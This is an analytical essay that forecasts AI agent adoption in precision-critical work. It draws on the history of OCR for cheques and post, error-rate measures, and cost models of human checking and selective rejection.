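# Forecasting AI adoption in precision-critical work from the history of imperfect automation

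## What precision-critical work is, and what the four histories can show

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts a picture of text into letters and digits that a computer can search or process. The software makes mistakes, and how much a mistake matters depends on how the text is used. Chronicling America, a US archive of old newspapers, lets anyone search more than 23 million pages through text that OCR software produced. Yarasavage (2025), in *Improving Machine-Readable Text for Newspapers in Chronicling America*, calls perfect accuracy on such material "virtually impossible". The errors matter little to most readers because, as the Library of Congress explains in *Technical Information*, important words tend to recur within an article. If the software misreads a word once but reads it correctly a few lines later, a search still finds the passage.

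A misread amount on a cheque can cost a great deal. In October 2023 a woman paid a cheque for £125,000 into her account at Barclays, and the bank credited her with £125. The words on the cheque were clear, but the decimal point in the figures was in the wrong place. By the time she noticed in late January, her partner, who had written the cheque, had died, and his account no longer held enough to pay the difference. In *DRN-5364091*, the Financial Ombudsman Service set her compensation at £500 and left her to seek the missing £124,875 from his estate. The decision does not record whether a machine or a clerk misread the cheque.

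People have been deciding for decades how much of this risk to accept from machines. Character recognition, machine translation, speech recognition and clinical decision support (software that advises doctors on diagnosis and treatment) all went into regular use while they still made errors that mattered. AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, are in a similar position now. The older technologies left a record of what error rates users accepted and how they checked the output. That record may help forecast where people will let agents act without a human check.

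### The terms

*Precision-critical work* is work in which one undetected error can cost far more than the task itself. An error that is caught may be only a nuisance. If a bank posts a $300 cheque as $3,000 through an encoding error, it should correct the account and notify the paying bank, according to a US government advice page, *I wrote a check for $300*. But in December 2009 an Alabama bank, Citizens, encoded a $100,000 cheque as $1,000 and took five weeks to notice. The customer's account at Troy Bank, which had to pay the cheque, held about $199,000 on the day the cheque first arrived. By the time Troy Bank paid the missing $99,000, the account could no longer cover it, and Troy Bank sued for $98,436. A lower court ruled for Citizens, but an appeal court reversed that judgment in an opinion that FindLaw publishes as *Troy Bank and Trust Company v. The Citizens Bank*. Under the rule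 at issue, which also appears in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4-209*, whoever encodes a cheque warrants to the later banks that the information is correct, and owes them the loss if it isn't.

Whether work is precision-critical depends on how a document is used, not on the document itself. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the example of a date, which is moderately important in a search index but is in the highest criticality class when it determines a filing deadline.

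Errors in an archive also do harm. *How to do lexical quality estimation* (2016), a study of a Finnish newspaper collection, cites an experiment by Savoy and Naji in which a 20% error rate cut retrieval performance by about 46% on average. Even so, users of the Finnish collection had complained relatively little. Search software can also compensate for errors. In *The TREC-5 Confusion Track* (2000), Kantor and Voorhees ran the same 49 searches on clean and corrupted copies of 55,600 documents. Methods that tried to reconstruct the original text generally did better than methods that took the corruption as given. The harm in such an archive comes from many missed documents, few of which matter much to anyone individually.

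*Imperfect automation* is a machine that does a task usefully but makes errors at a known, non-negligible rate. *Adoption* means regular use in real work, so a pilot or a demonstration doesn't count. Adoption may be checked or unchecked, and a forecaster learns little from a claim that banks or hospitals "adopted" a system without knowing which.

The *verification regime* is the rule for who or what checks the output, how much of it is checked, and whether that happens before or after it takes effect. Suppose a bank uses a machine to read cheque amounts. Under *unchecked use*, the bank pays whatever amount the machine reads. Under *full checking*, a clerk looks at every cheque before the money moves. Under *selective checking*, the machine attaches a confidence score to each reading, the bank accepts readings with high scores, and clerks deal with the rest. Checks can fail both before and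 after payment. Barclays conceded that its clearing team should have rejected the £125,000 cheque outright because the words and figures disagreed. The error also got past a later check, the monthly statements Barclays sent the customer, which showed the wrong amount.

The *reliability threshold* is the error rate below which a given user will deploy a system under a given form of checking. One machine therefore has several thresholds. A bank might accept a cheque-reading machine that gets one amount in twenty wrong if clerks review every cheque, but reject one that gets one in a thousand wrong if nobody reviews them.

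This leaves two possible explanations for why the older machines spread, and they lead to different forecasts. If the machines spread mainly because their error rates fell far enough, then the error rate is the thing to watch in agents. If they spread wherever somebody found a cheap way to catch the errors, an agent with a mediocre error rate could be adopted early in some jobs while a much more accurate one went unused in others.

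### How to measure error

The usual measure for character recognition is the *character error rate*. An evaluator compares the machine's text with a correct transcript and counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn one into the other:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of substituted characters, *D* the number the machine left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of characters in the correct transcript. The *word error rate* applies the same formula to words and is the standard measure for speech recognition. It can exceed 100%, because a machine can add more words than the speaker said. Both measures count every error equally. If a doctor dictates "no history of cancer" and the software drops the first word, the word error rate for the phrase is 25%, the same as if it had garbled "history".

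For precision-critical work, the *field error rate* is usually more informative than the character error rate. A field is one unit of information, such as an amount, a date or an account number, and it counts as correct only if all of it is correct. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test of how well AI models read financial documents, includes a case in which an expert judged a model's reading good overall although it gave 21,829,000 where the document had 21,429,000. This error changes the amount by 400,000 but adds only 0.05 percentage points to the character error rate on a page of 2,000 characters.

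A small error rate per character becomes a large error rate per field when fields are long. If a machine reads each character correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it reads a field of *n* characters correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% character accuracy, it reads a 20-character field correctly with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so it gets nearly one field in five wrong.

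| Character accuracy | Wrong fields, 5 characters | Wrong fields, 10 characters | Wrong fields, 20 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| 99% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 99.99% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

If a form has ten 20-character fields, a machine with 99% character accuracy would read the whole form correctly only 13% of the time. To read 99% of individual 20-character fields correctly, it would need about 99.95% character accuracy.

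The assumption that errors are independent is often false. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, assembled 10,000 five-digit US postal codes from real handwritten digits, with each code in one person's handwriting. The best classifier misread 0.83% of single digits on a standard test. If its errors were independent, it would have misread 4.1% of the codes, but it misread 2.99%. Wagstaff thinks the different mix of digits in postal codes probably explains part of the gap. Errors also bunch together on bad originals. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scanned financial records, misread digits affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. At a given error rate, bunching means fewer fields contain errors, because several errors fall in the same field. If 1% of characters are misread, the share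 of 20-character fields with an error can range from 1%, if the errors fill whole fields, to 20%, if no two errors share a field.

A forecaster can't safely infer field error rates from character error rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran large comparisons of OCR systems in 1992, on isolated characters, and in 1994, on fields from real census forms. Many organisations entered both. *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996) reports no correlation between these organisations' character error rates in 1992 and their field error rates in 1994.

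Even the field error rate doesn't measure how easy an error is to spot or how much it costs. About half of the wrong postal codes in Wagstaff's test were codes that don't exist, so a lookup would catch them. In a parallel test on artificial cheque amounts, the same classifier got 3.32% of amounts wrong, but only 0.06% of all its readings were impossible as amounts, because almost any string of digits is a plausible sum of money. Another classifier misread more amounts (4.60%), but its errors added up to fewer dollars.

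Showing that a system meets a strict threshold also takes a lot of evidence. If a machine makes no errors on *n* independent test items, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Reading 300 cheques without error therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 2,995 error-free items, by Lonkar's calculation, and more if the items resemble one another, as invoices from a single supplier do.

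Clinical systems often give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has a disease, and a single error rate would combine missed cases with false alarms. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) illustrate both in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, using a blood-test measure for prostate cancer in 2,162 men and taking biopsy results as the truth. The test flagged 489 of the 499 men who had clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It cleared only 263 of the 1,663 who did not, a specificity of 16%. Raising the cut-off lowered sensitivity to 72% and raised specificity to 57%, so the user of such a test chooses which mistake to make more often.

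The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common the condition is. Of the men the test flagged, 26% had cancer. If only 10 of the 2,162 men had been ill, about one flag in 185 would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. A system tested in a hospital full of sick patients can therefore keep its measured accuracy in general screening and still produce mostly false alarms.

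### Forecasting from a reference class

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people who plan a project tend to reason from its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the remedy, reference-class forecasting. The forecaster finds a class of similar past cases, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new case in that distribution.

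Kahneman's own example was a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The expert had known this when making the first estimate but hadn't used it. The team took eight years.

One way to forecast the adoption of AI agents is to ask what happened when earlier machines offered useful but unreliable help with similar work. The habit that Kahneman and Tversky criticised would here mean listing what agents can do and imagining offices using them for it. Flyvbjerg warns that a suitable reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, but forecasters have still tried the method on harder AI questions. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected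 reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI while granting that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The adoption of error-prone machines has plenty of precedent. Four technologies are too few for a statistical distribution, so the method applies here only loosely, but their histories include many separate decisions by banks, publishers, hospitals and others about whether to use a machine and how to check it.

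These four make a plausible class because they have long records, researchers published their error rates, and we know how users checked the output. Each also took on work that people already did, so we can compare it with a human standard.

Research on electronic character recognition began in the 1950s and at first dealt only with machine print in fixed formats. Cheaper imaging and computing revived interest in the late 1980s, this time including handwriting on forms. Wilson and colleagues describe commercial systems in which OCR replaced the first round of typing and people then made corrections.

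Machine translation had its first well-known public demonstration in 1954. Early systems relied on rules that linguists wrote by hand. IBM researchers revived a statistical approach around 1990, and neural networks displaced it in the mid-2010s.

In 1952, Bell Labs built a speech recogniser that could identify spoken digits. Telephone companies used recognisers with very small vocabularies in the early 1990s, and dictation software for continuous speech reached ordinary buyers in 1997. Programs that draft clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations spread in the 2020s.

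Clinical decision support began with research programs in the 1970s, such as Stanford's MYCIN, which advised on antibiotics. Alerts inside prescribing software came later. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image.

The four technologies differ a good deal in how easily a person can check their output. A clerk can compare a cheque with the machine's reading at a glance. Checking a translation properly takes someone who knows both languages, and the people who most need the translation don't. A speaker can correct a dictated sentence while still remembering it, but anyone else has to replay the recording. A doctor who checks a diagnosis may have to repeat much of the diagnostic work, and the correct diagnosis may become clear only months later or never.

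Errors have more serious consequences in some of the technologies than in others, and clinical errors are the most serious because they can injure people. The consequences vary at least as much within each technology. For example, a tourist can use a translation engine to read a menu, and a manufacturer can use the same engine to publish safety instructions. Such comparisons are especially useful because the machine is the same in both uses. If people trusted it for one use but not the other, the most likely reasons are how serious an error would have been and whether anyone could have caught it.

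## When imperfect automation pays: the arithmetic of checking

An error-prone machine is worth using when the work it saves is worth more than the harm from its mistakes plus the effort of catching them. Eight quantities, each an average per item, determine the result. An item is one unit of work, such as a cheque, a page of translation, or a whole task for an AI agent. An agent's chance of making an error grows with the number of steps in the task.

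- *h*: the cost of doing the item by hand
- *m*: the cost of running the machine
- *v*: the cost of checking the machine's output
- *f*: the cost of fixing an error that the checker finds
- *p*: the machine's error rate
- *q*: the error rate of a person who does the work by hand
- *d*: the share of the machine's errors that the check catches
- *L*: the loss from an undetected error

A person working by hand costs *h* per item and makes an error costing *L* with probability *q*, so the expected cost per item is *h* + *qL*. Automation pays only if its expected cost per item is lower.

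### The three break-even conditions

Under unchecked use, the expected cost is *m* + *pL*. This is lower than the cost of hand work when

$$p < q + \frac{h-m}{L}$$

The machine can be less accurate than the person by up to the saving per item divided by *L*, the loss from an error. This margin is large when *L* is small. As *L* grows, the margin shrinks towards zero, and the machine has to be about as accurate as the person it replaces.

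Under full checking, the user pays for the machine and the check on every item. With probability *pd* the checker finds an error and somebody fixes it. With probability *p*(1 − *d*) the error gets through and causes the loss. Full checking pays when

$$m + v + p\,d\,f + p(1-d)L < h + qL$$

The error rate after checking is *p*(1 − *d*). When *L* is very large, only the terms containing *L* matter, and the condition approaches *p* < *q*/(1 − *d*). If the check catches 90% of errors, the user can therefore tolerate a machine that makes up to ten times as many errors as the person.

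Under selective checking, the machine processes everything, the user accepts a share *k* of its answers (the coverage), and a person does the rest by hand. If the error rate among accepted answers is *e*, the expected cost is *m* + *keL* + (1 − *k*)(*h* + *qL*). Setting this below *h* + *qL* and simplifying gives

$$k\,[\,h + (q-e)L\,] > m$$

The machine's overall error rate *p* no longer appears in the calculation. Even if the machine does terribly on the items that go to a person, the user loses only the cost of running it.

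Suppose a clerk copies data from invoices for $1.00 each and gets 0.5% of them wrong. A machine does it for 5 cents and gets 2% wrong. Checking an invoice costs 30 cents and catches 90% of the errors, and fixing an error means redoing the invoice for $1.00. If the firm accepts only the 80% of the machine's readings with the highest confidence scores, 0.2% of those are wrong. The table gives the expected cost per invoice when an undetected error costs $10 and when it costs $1,000.

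| | *L* = $10 | *L* = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $1.05 | $6.00 |
| Unchecked use | $0.25 | $20.05 |
| Full checking | $0.39 | $2.37 |
| Selective checking | $0.28 | $2.85 |
| Reliability threshold, unchecked use | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Reliability threshold, full checking | 36.8% | 5.6% |

At a loss of $10 per error, unchecked use is cheapest, and it would still pay if the machine made twenty times as many errors as the clerk. At $1,000, the highest error rate at which unchecked use pays falls to just under 0.6%, barely above the clerk's 0.5%, and unchecked use of this machine becomes by far the worst option. Full checking still beats unchecked hand work at that loss, but only if the checker catches at least 72% of the errors, and human checkers often catch fewer than their employers assume.

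There is a hidden assumption in the table, which is that nobody checks the clerk. Where an error costs $1,000, many firms would have a second person look at the clerk's work too. If that check also costs 30 cents and catches 90% of errors, checked hand work costs $1.80 per invoice, and the machine with full checking no longer pays. Since the firm pays for the check either way, *v* cancels out, and the machine has to satisfy

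$$p < q + \frac{h-m}{d f + (1-d)L}$$

which is about 1.4% in this example. A forecaster therefore needs to know how people checked the work before the machine arrived.

### Why checking must be much cheaper than doing

If the machine and its checker together are about as accurate as a person working alone, the losses on the two sides cancel, and full checking pays when *v* + *pdf* is less than *h* − *m*. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security and IT work, also holds the quality of the final output at the human level. It finds that the decisive factors are accuracy and the cost of correcting errors, not the price of the AI model. When *m* is small, whether full checking pays depends mainly on whether checking and fixing cost less than doing the work from scratch.

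Scanning a page and correcting it may well not save time over typing it. A proofreader has to read every word of both the scan and the original, which takes a good part of the time a fast typist needs to type the page, and then has to make the corrections. In Humanist's *3.1278 correcting and scanning (70)* (1990), a digest of messages among scholars who used computers, Tzvee Zahavy regretted having had a 365-page book scanned, because putting the text in order was taking about twice as long as having a secretary type it. Another scholar replied that for people without a typist, scanning was the only viable alternative to retyping everything themselves. The same software could be worth using for the second scholar but not for Zahavy, because *h* was different.

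Full checking should save time in translation, unlike in typing. A translator usually takes much longer to compose a page in another language than to read a draft against the source, so they can make a fair number of corrections and still save time. The main prediction to test against the histories is that full checking saves time only where checking is much faster than doing the work. It can therefore work for translation but not for typing, even if the typing machine makes fewer errors.

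The prediction has an exception when *L* is very large. Even a slow check can then be worthwhile, because two looks at an item catch more errors than one. But the same reasoning applies to work done by hand, and once people check that too, the machine's advantage depends on its error rate and the cost of fixes.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, provides measurements of *h* and *v* for professional work. Experts compared AI output with a human professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of these tasks, the work took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 (*h*), and reviewing an AI model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86 (*v*). The paper also calculates the expected cost if an expert runs the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand when the result isn't good enough. If *w* is the share of tasks on which the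 model's output beats the professional's, that cost is *m* + *v* + (1 − *w*)*h*. This is full checking by an expert who catches every failure.

Ignoring *m*, the routine saves money when *w* is above *v*/*h*, or about 24%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons, and using it this way cost more than working without it. GPT-5 won 39% and cut the cost by about 15%. Both models are now well out of date, but better models don't remove the cost of review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that with GPT-5's running time and the same review time, the routine could be at most 3.6 times as fast as unaided work, even if the model never failed.

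Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the time organisations spend reviewing human work, which makes the AI look worse than it should, and *L*, which makes it look better. They acknowledge that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive, and their experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic. So the 24% figure, though a guide for ordinary office work, is a poor one for precision-critical work.

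The conditions above also treat *v* and *d* as fixed, but in practice a checker who spends longer catches more. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the depth of checking as the worker's choice, which can range from a quick check that catches obvious errors to redoing a calculation or consulting an expert.

Lijo works out how long a sensible checker would spend. Assume that a draft contains at most one important error and that finding it takes *t* minutes of looking on average, with a chance of 1 − e^(−*V*/*t*) of finding it within *V* minutes. If all costs are in minutes, checking is worth starting only when

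$$p > \frac{t}{L-f}$$

With 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to fix it and 600 lost if it gets through, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of about 0.85%. If the machine is worse than that, the checker should keep looking until the expected residual error falls to 0.85%, whether the machine starts at 10% or 2%. Until the machine is good enough to use unchecked, improving it therefore saves checking time but doesn't change the residual error. The exact result depends on the assumed detection curve, and Lijo finds that the residual error drifts under other curves.

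A user in Lijo's example would need to audit 352 drafts without finding a failure before stopping the checks, by the same calculation as for the error-free cheques. A user who instead guesses that the machine is ten times as reliable as it is can save about 12 minutes of work per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted.

### The error-rejection curve

Under selective checking, the user sets the minimum confidence score for accepting an answer. A stricter cut-off lowers coverage and should lower the error rate among the accepted answers. The *error-rejection curve* plots that error rate against the share of items rejected. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-off in terms of accuracy, which rises as coverage falls.

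Suppose the invoice machine has the following curve. The costs assume that a clerk does the rejected invoices by hand.

| Share rejected | Error among accepted | Cost per invoice, *L* = $10 | Cost per invoice, *L* = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | $0.25 | $20.05 |
| 5% | 1.0% | $0.20 | $9.85 |
| 10% | 0.5% | $0.20 | $5.15 |
| 20% | 0.2% | $0.28 | $2.85 |
| 40% | 0.1% | $0.48 | $3.05 |

Rejecting the least certain 5% of invoices halves the error rate, while raising the share rejected from 20% to 40% removes only another tenth of a percentage point. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that diminishing returns of this kind are a general property of the best possible rejection rule. That rule, from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is to accept an answer only when its chance of being wrong is less than the cost of rejecting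 it divided by the cost of an error. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, so the user should accept any answer that is more than 80% likely to be right, whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

The firm should accept an invoice reading when that reading's own chance of error is below *q* + *h*/*L*. This is the condition for unchecked use applied to each item instead of to the average, except that the cost *m* drops out because the firm has already run the machine. At *L* = $1,000 the limit is 0.6%. The invoices between the 20% and 40% cut-offs have an error rate of about 0.5%, so the firm should accept them, and its cost per invoice rises if it doesn't.

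Suppose a rival machine gets only 1% of invoices wrong, but its confidence scores give no clue to which ones. Its error-rejection curve is flat, because 1% of the accepted invoices are wrong however many the firm rejects. At *L* = $1,000 the rival costs $10.05 per invoice unchecked, and passing invoices to the clerk only lowers that towards the cost of hand work. The rival could match the first machine's $2.85 without checks only if its error rate fell to 0.28%, about a seventh of the first machine's. The rival is still useful if somebody checks every invoice. But where nobody can do that, because there are too many items or the output has to take effect at once, the less accurate machine could go into use years before the more accurate one.

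*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured this effect with four AI models on six kinds of document work at financial firms, such as extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling balances. When the tool gave answers without confidence scores, reviewers had no basis for skipping any of them, so they would have to review 100% of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share that needed review fell to 49%, even though accuracy fell slightly, from 96.2% to 94.8%.

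The saving is uncertain. Ahuja set the cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, and the residual error exceeded the 1% limit in 3 of 20 configurations. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. On summaries of real filings, the confidence scores barely helped identify which claims were correct.

A score can fail because the machine misjudges a kind of item that is common in its training data, or because the item is unlike anything in that data. Hendrickx and colleagues call the respective remedies ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Many standard classifiers can support only ambiguity rejection. Such a classifier may give a low score to a smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8, but a high score to a misread form from a new supplier. Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are badly wrong, according to work by Fumera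 and colleagues cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010).

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested ways of dividing work between people and an AI model in an online experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each was true. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and sent uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for those cases barely improved accuracy. When people saw a confident estimate, they were less accurate than the AI alone, because they gave too much weight to their own judgment.

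Splitting cases between people and the AI became less valuable as the AI improved. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best split would still send a substantial share of cases to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This comparison leaves out the cost of people's time. Including it would strengthen the case for full automation, at least for statements like these.

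### Two economic models

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses a user who knows how good an AI system is on average but can't tell which tasks it will get wrong. The model places all possible tasks along a line. The AI has the correct answers at random points, averaging λ per unit of length, and fills the gaps by drawing straight lines between them. The correct answer varies along the line as a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), so the AI's errors are largest in the middle of long gaps.

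The average gap has length 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of length 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. In a gap of length *X*, the average squared error is *X*/6. The user can therefore expect a squared error of 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap would suggest. Let *T* be the gain from a correct answer over the user's alternative, divided by the cost of each unit of squared error. A user who can't see where the gaps are should adopt the AI when

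$$T \ge \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

Gans illustrates the doubling effect with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate an average of 6 metres should refuse to cross, although the 5-metre average makes the bridge look safe. Similarly, a benchmark that covers each area of work equally can make an AI look more reliable than its users will find it.

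If users can see how reliable the AI is on each task, it has some value to them at any level of average accuracy, because they can stick to the short spans. Below the threshold, small improvements in the AI benefit only these users, because the others won't adopt it. Well above the threshold, seeing how reliable the AI is on each task matters less, which fits what Agarwal and colleagues found with a stronger model.

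Like the condition for unchecked use, the threshold compares expected error with the gain relative to the cost of error. But the model simplifies a lot. Real tasks don't lie along a line, and a cost that rises smoothly with squared error poorly describes a cheque that is wrong by a factor of a thousand. The bigger problem for forecasting is that Gans uses one number, *T*, for both low stakes and easy checking, which have different effects in the break-even conditions. Low stakes (a low *L*) lead to unchecked use, while easy checking (a low *v*) leads to full checking.

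Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put checking at the centre. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They give each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the truth about an outcome to emerge, divided by the checker's experience. A firm automates a task if a machine is cheaper than a worker's wage, and can afford to verify it if the cost is within a fixed budget. This sorts tasks into four groups:

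| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the simplest version of the model, the share of tasks that are cheap to automate grows in proportion to computing power until it reaches 100%. Doubling computing power would raise that share from 40% to 80%, but would not change the share that people can afford to verify. If people can afford to verify 50% of tasks, at least 30% would then be in the runaway risk zone, where firms have a private incentive to use AI without verifying its work. Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as automation removes the junior work that would have given future checkers experience.

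Their model has no error rate for individual tasks. Each task is either affordable to verify or not, and AI work that nobody verifies adds nothing to productive capacity. Under the break-even conditions, however, unchecked use can make sense if *p* or *L* is low enough, and a firm can verify only part of a task's output. The model also takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. It ties the cost of checking to how long the truth takes to emerge, and this suits a venture capital investment much better than a cheque, which a clerk can verify at a glance.

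The runaway risk zone shows that the firm choosing the machine may not bear all of *L*, which the break-even conditions can hide. Suppose an undetected invoice error costs $1,000 in total but the firm pays only $10 of it. The firm would prefer unchecked use to hand work, because unchecked use costs it 25 cents per invoice instead of $1.05. Counting everyone's losses, unchecked use costs $20.05 per invoice, compared with $6.00 for hand work. The rule that let Troy Bank sue over a wrongly encoded cheque counters this incentive by making the bank that encodes a cheque pay for the error.

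## Character recognition: machines that pass hard cases to people

### Cheques

In the 1990s, banks considered a cheque-reading machine worth buying if it read 50% of cheques correctly and got no more than about 1% wrong. It could reject the remaining 49% for human operators to read. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), who built such a machine at AT&T, report this threshold in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. Because the 1% is a share of all cheques, about 2% of the amounts the machine accepted could be wrong.

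That may seem lax for precision-critical work, and LeCun and colleagues don't explain it. But clerks make typing errors too, and a bank has other chances to catch a misread amount. For example, the cheques in a deposit should add up to the total on the deposit slip.

The machine read the amount in figures and ignored the amount in words. It worked in five steps:

1. It picked out areas of the cheque that might contain the amount.
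2. It cut the ink in each area into pieces, in several alternative ways.
3. A neural network compared each piece with 95 possible characters and gave each match a penalty, which was low if the match was good.
4. It discarded any string of characters that couldn't be a sum of money.
5. It chose the remaining string with the lowest total penalty.

The lowest penalty is no use as a confidence score on its own, because penalties from different cheques aren't comparable. LeCun and colleagues therefore compared the best reading with its rivals on the same cheque. If a path is one way of cutting up the ink and labelling the pieces, the estimated probability that a reading is correct is

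$$P(\text{reading} \mid \text{image}) \approx \frac{\sum_{\text{paths that give this reading}} e^{-\text{penalty}}}{\sum_{\text{all valid paths}} e^{-\text{penalty}}}$$

Suppose the best reading of one cheque has a penalty of 2.0 and its only rival has 2.1. The best reading has a probability of about 52%, so the cheque should go to a person. On a second cheque, with fainter ink, the best reading has a penalty of 5 and its only rival has 12. The best reading now has a probability of 99.9%, so the machine can accept it even though its penalty is higher than the first cheque's.

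On 646 business cheques with printed amounts, the machine read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor read 68% of the same cheques correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 31%. The improvement cut the share of cheques passed to operators by almost half but left the error rate about the same. One per cent of 646 is only six or seven cheques, so the error rates are rough.

Handwritten amounts on personal cheques were much harder to read, but the machine was one of the first to pass the banks' threshold on a realistic mixture of both kinds. Several US banks began using it in June 1996. LeCun and colleagues put the volume at millions of cheques a day in one passage and millions a month in another.

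### Post

The US Postal Service divided the work the same way on a much larger scale. Its machines had sorted printed addresses since the mid-1960s, but systems for handwritten addresses arrived only in 1996, according to *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service* by Srihari and Setlur, whose laboratory worked on the problem.

When the Remote Computer Reader programme began in 1995, the sorting machine sprayed a fluorescent barcode on any letter it couldn't read, and the letter went into a tray. Meanwhile, a separate computer tried to read an image of the envelope. About half an hour later, the letter went through the machine again, and the machine used the barcode to look up the computer's result. Brian Tanton, a vice president of Lockheed Martin, the Postal Service's partner in the programme, gives this account in Mailing Systems Technology.

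The computer tried to match what it read to a database of real addresses. If it found no match, it sent the image to a remote encoding centre, where a worker called a keyer typed in the address. The centre then sent the result to the sorting office, where the letter had stayed, as described in USPS's *Postal Operations*. Keyers often took little more than a second per image, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), so passing a hard case to a person took little labour.

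At first the computers could read only 2% of handwriting. Tanton dates this figure to 1995, while Mayer dates it to 1997 in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*. The most recent figure, from USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone*, covers all addresses, not only handwritten ones.

| Year | What the computers could read | What people keyed that year | Source |
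|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2% of handwritten addresses, 35% of printed ones | | Mailing Systems Technology |
| 1996 | 35% of the mail they handled | 24 billion pieces | Srihari and Setlur |
| 1997 | 23% of handwritten addresses | 19 billion images | Mailing Systems Technology; The Salt Lake Tribune |
| 1998 | 52% of handwritten addresses | | Mailing Systems Technology |
| 2004 | 90% of the mail they handled | 6 billion pieces | Srihari and Setlur |
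| Mid-2000s | 89% of handwritten addresses, 94% of printed ones | | Mailing Systems Technology |
| 2015 | 99% of letters, 80% of packages | 2 billion images | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| 2024 | About 99% of all addresses | About 0.8 billion images | USPS |

The Postal Service had 55 encoding centres in the late 1990s, 15 in 2005 and one from 2014. The centres once employed about 32,000 keyers, according to The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union. The last one, in Salt Lake City, had a little over 730 employees in 2024.

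USPS attributes the closures to better character recognition and a big decline in handwritten letters. Until 2004, better recognition can explain the whole fall in keying. People keyed 24 billion pieces in 1996. If those were the 65% that the computers couldn't read, the computers were handling about 37 billion pieces a year. The same calculation gives 60 billion for 2004, while Tanton's figure for the mid-2000s is 47 billion, so the volume had grown by either figure. At the 1996 reading rate, people would have had to key between 31 and 39 billion pieces in 2004, but they keyed only 6 billion. A shift from handwriting to print can't explain the improvement, because in 1995 the computers could read only 35% of printed addresses.

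The decline in mail probably mattered more in later years. By 2015 the computers could read 99% of letters, so they had little room to improve. Yet the number of images that people keyed fell by more than half over the next nine years. The likely causes are fewer handwritten letters and better reading of packages, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

A machine can raise its coverage by guessing more often, so the reading rates mean little without a limit on errors. Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju, in *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, call for a "very low threshold" but give no number in their outline of the tests. They say a wrong address raises the cost of delivery and damages the Postal Service's reputation. Most misread addresses probably only delay a letter, so ordinary mail is barely precision-critical. But at 47 billion pieces a year,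 an error rate of 1% would misdirect 470 million.

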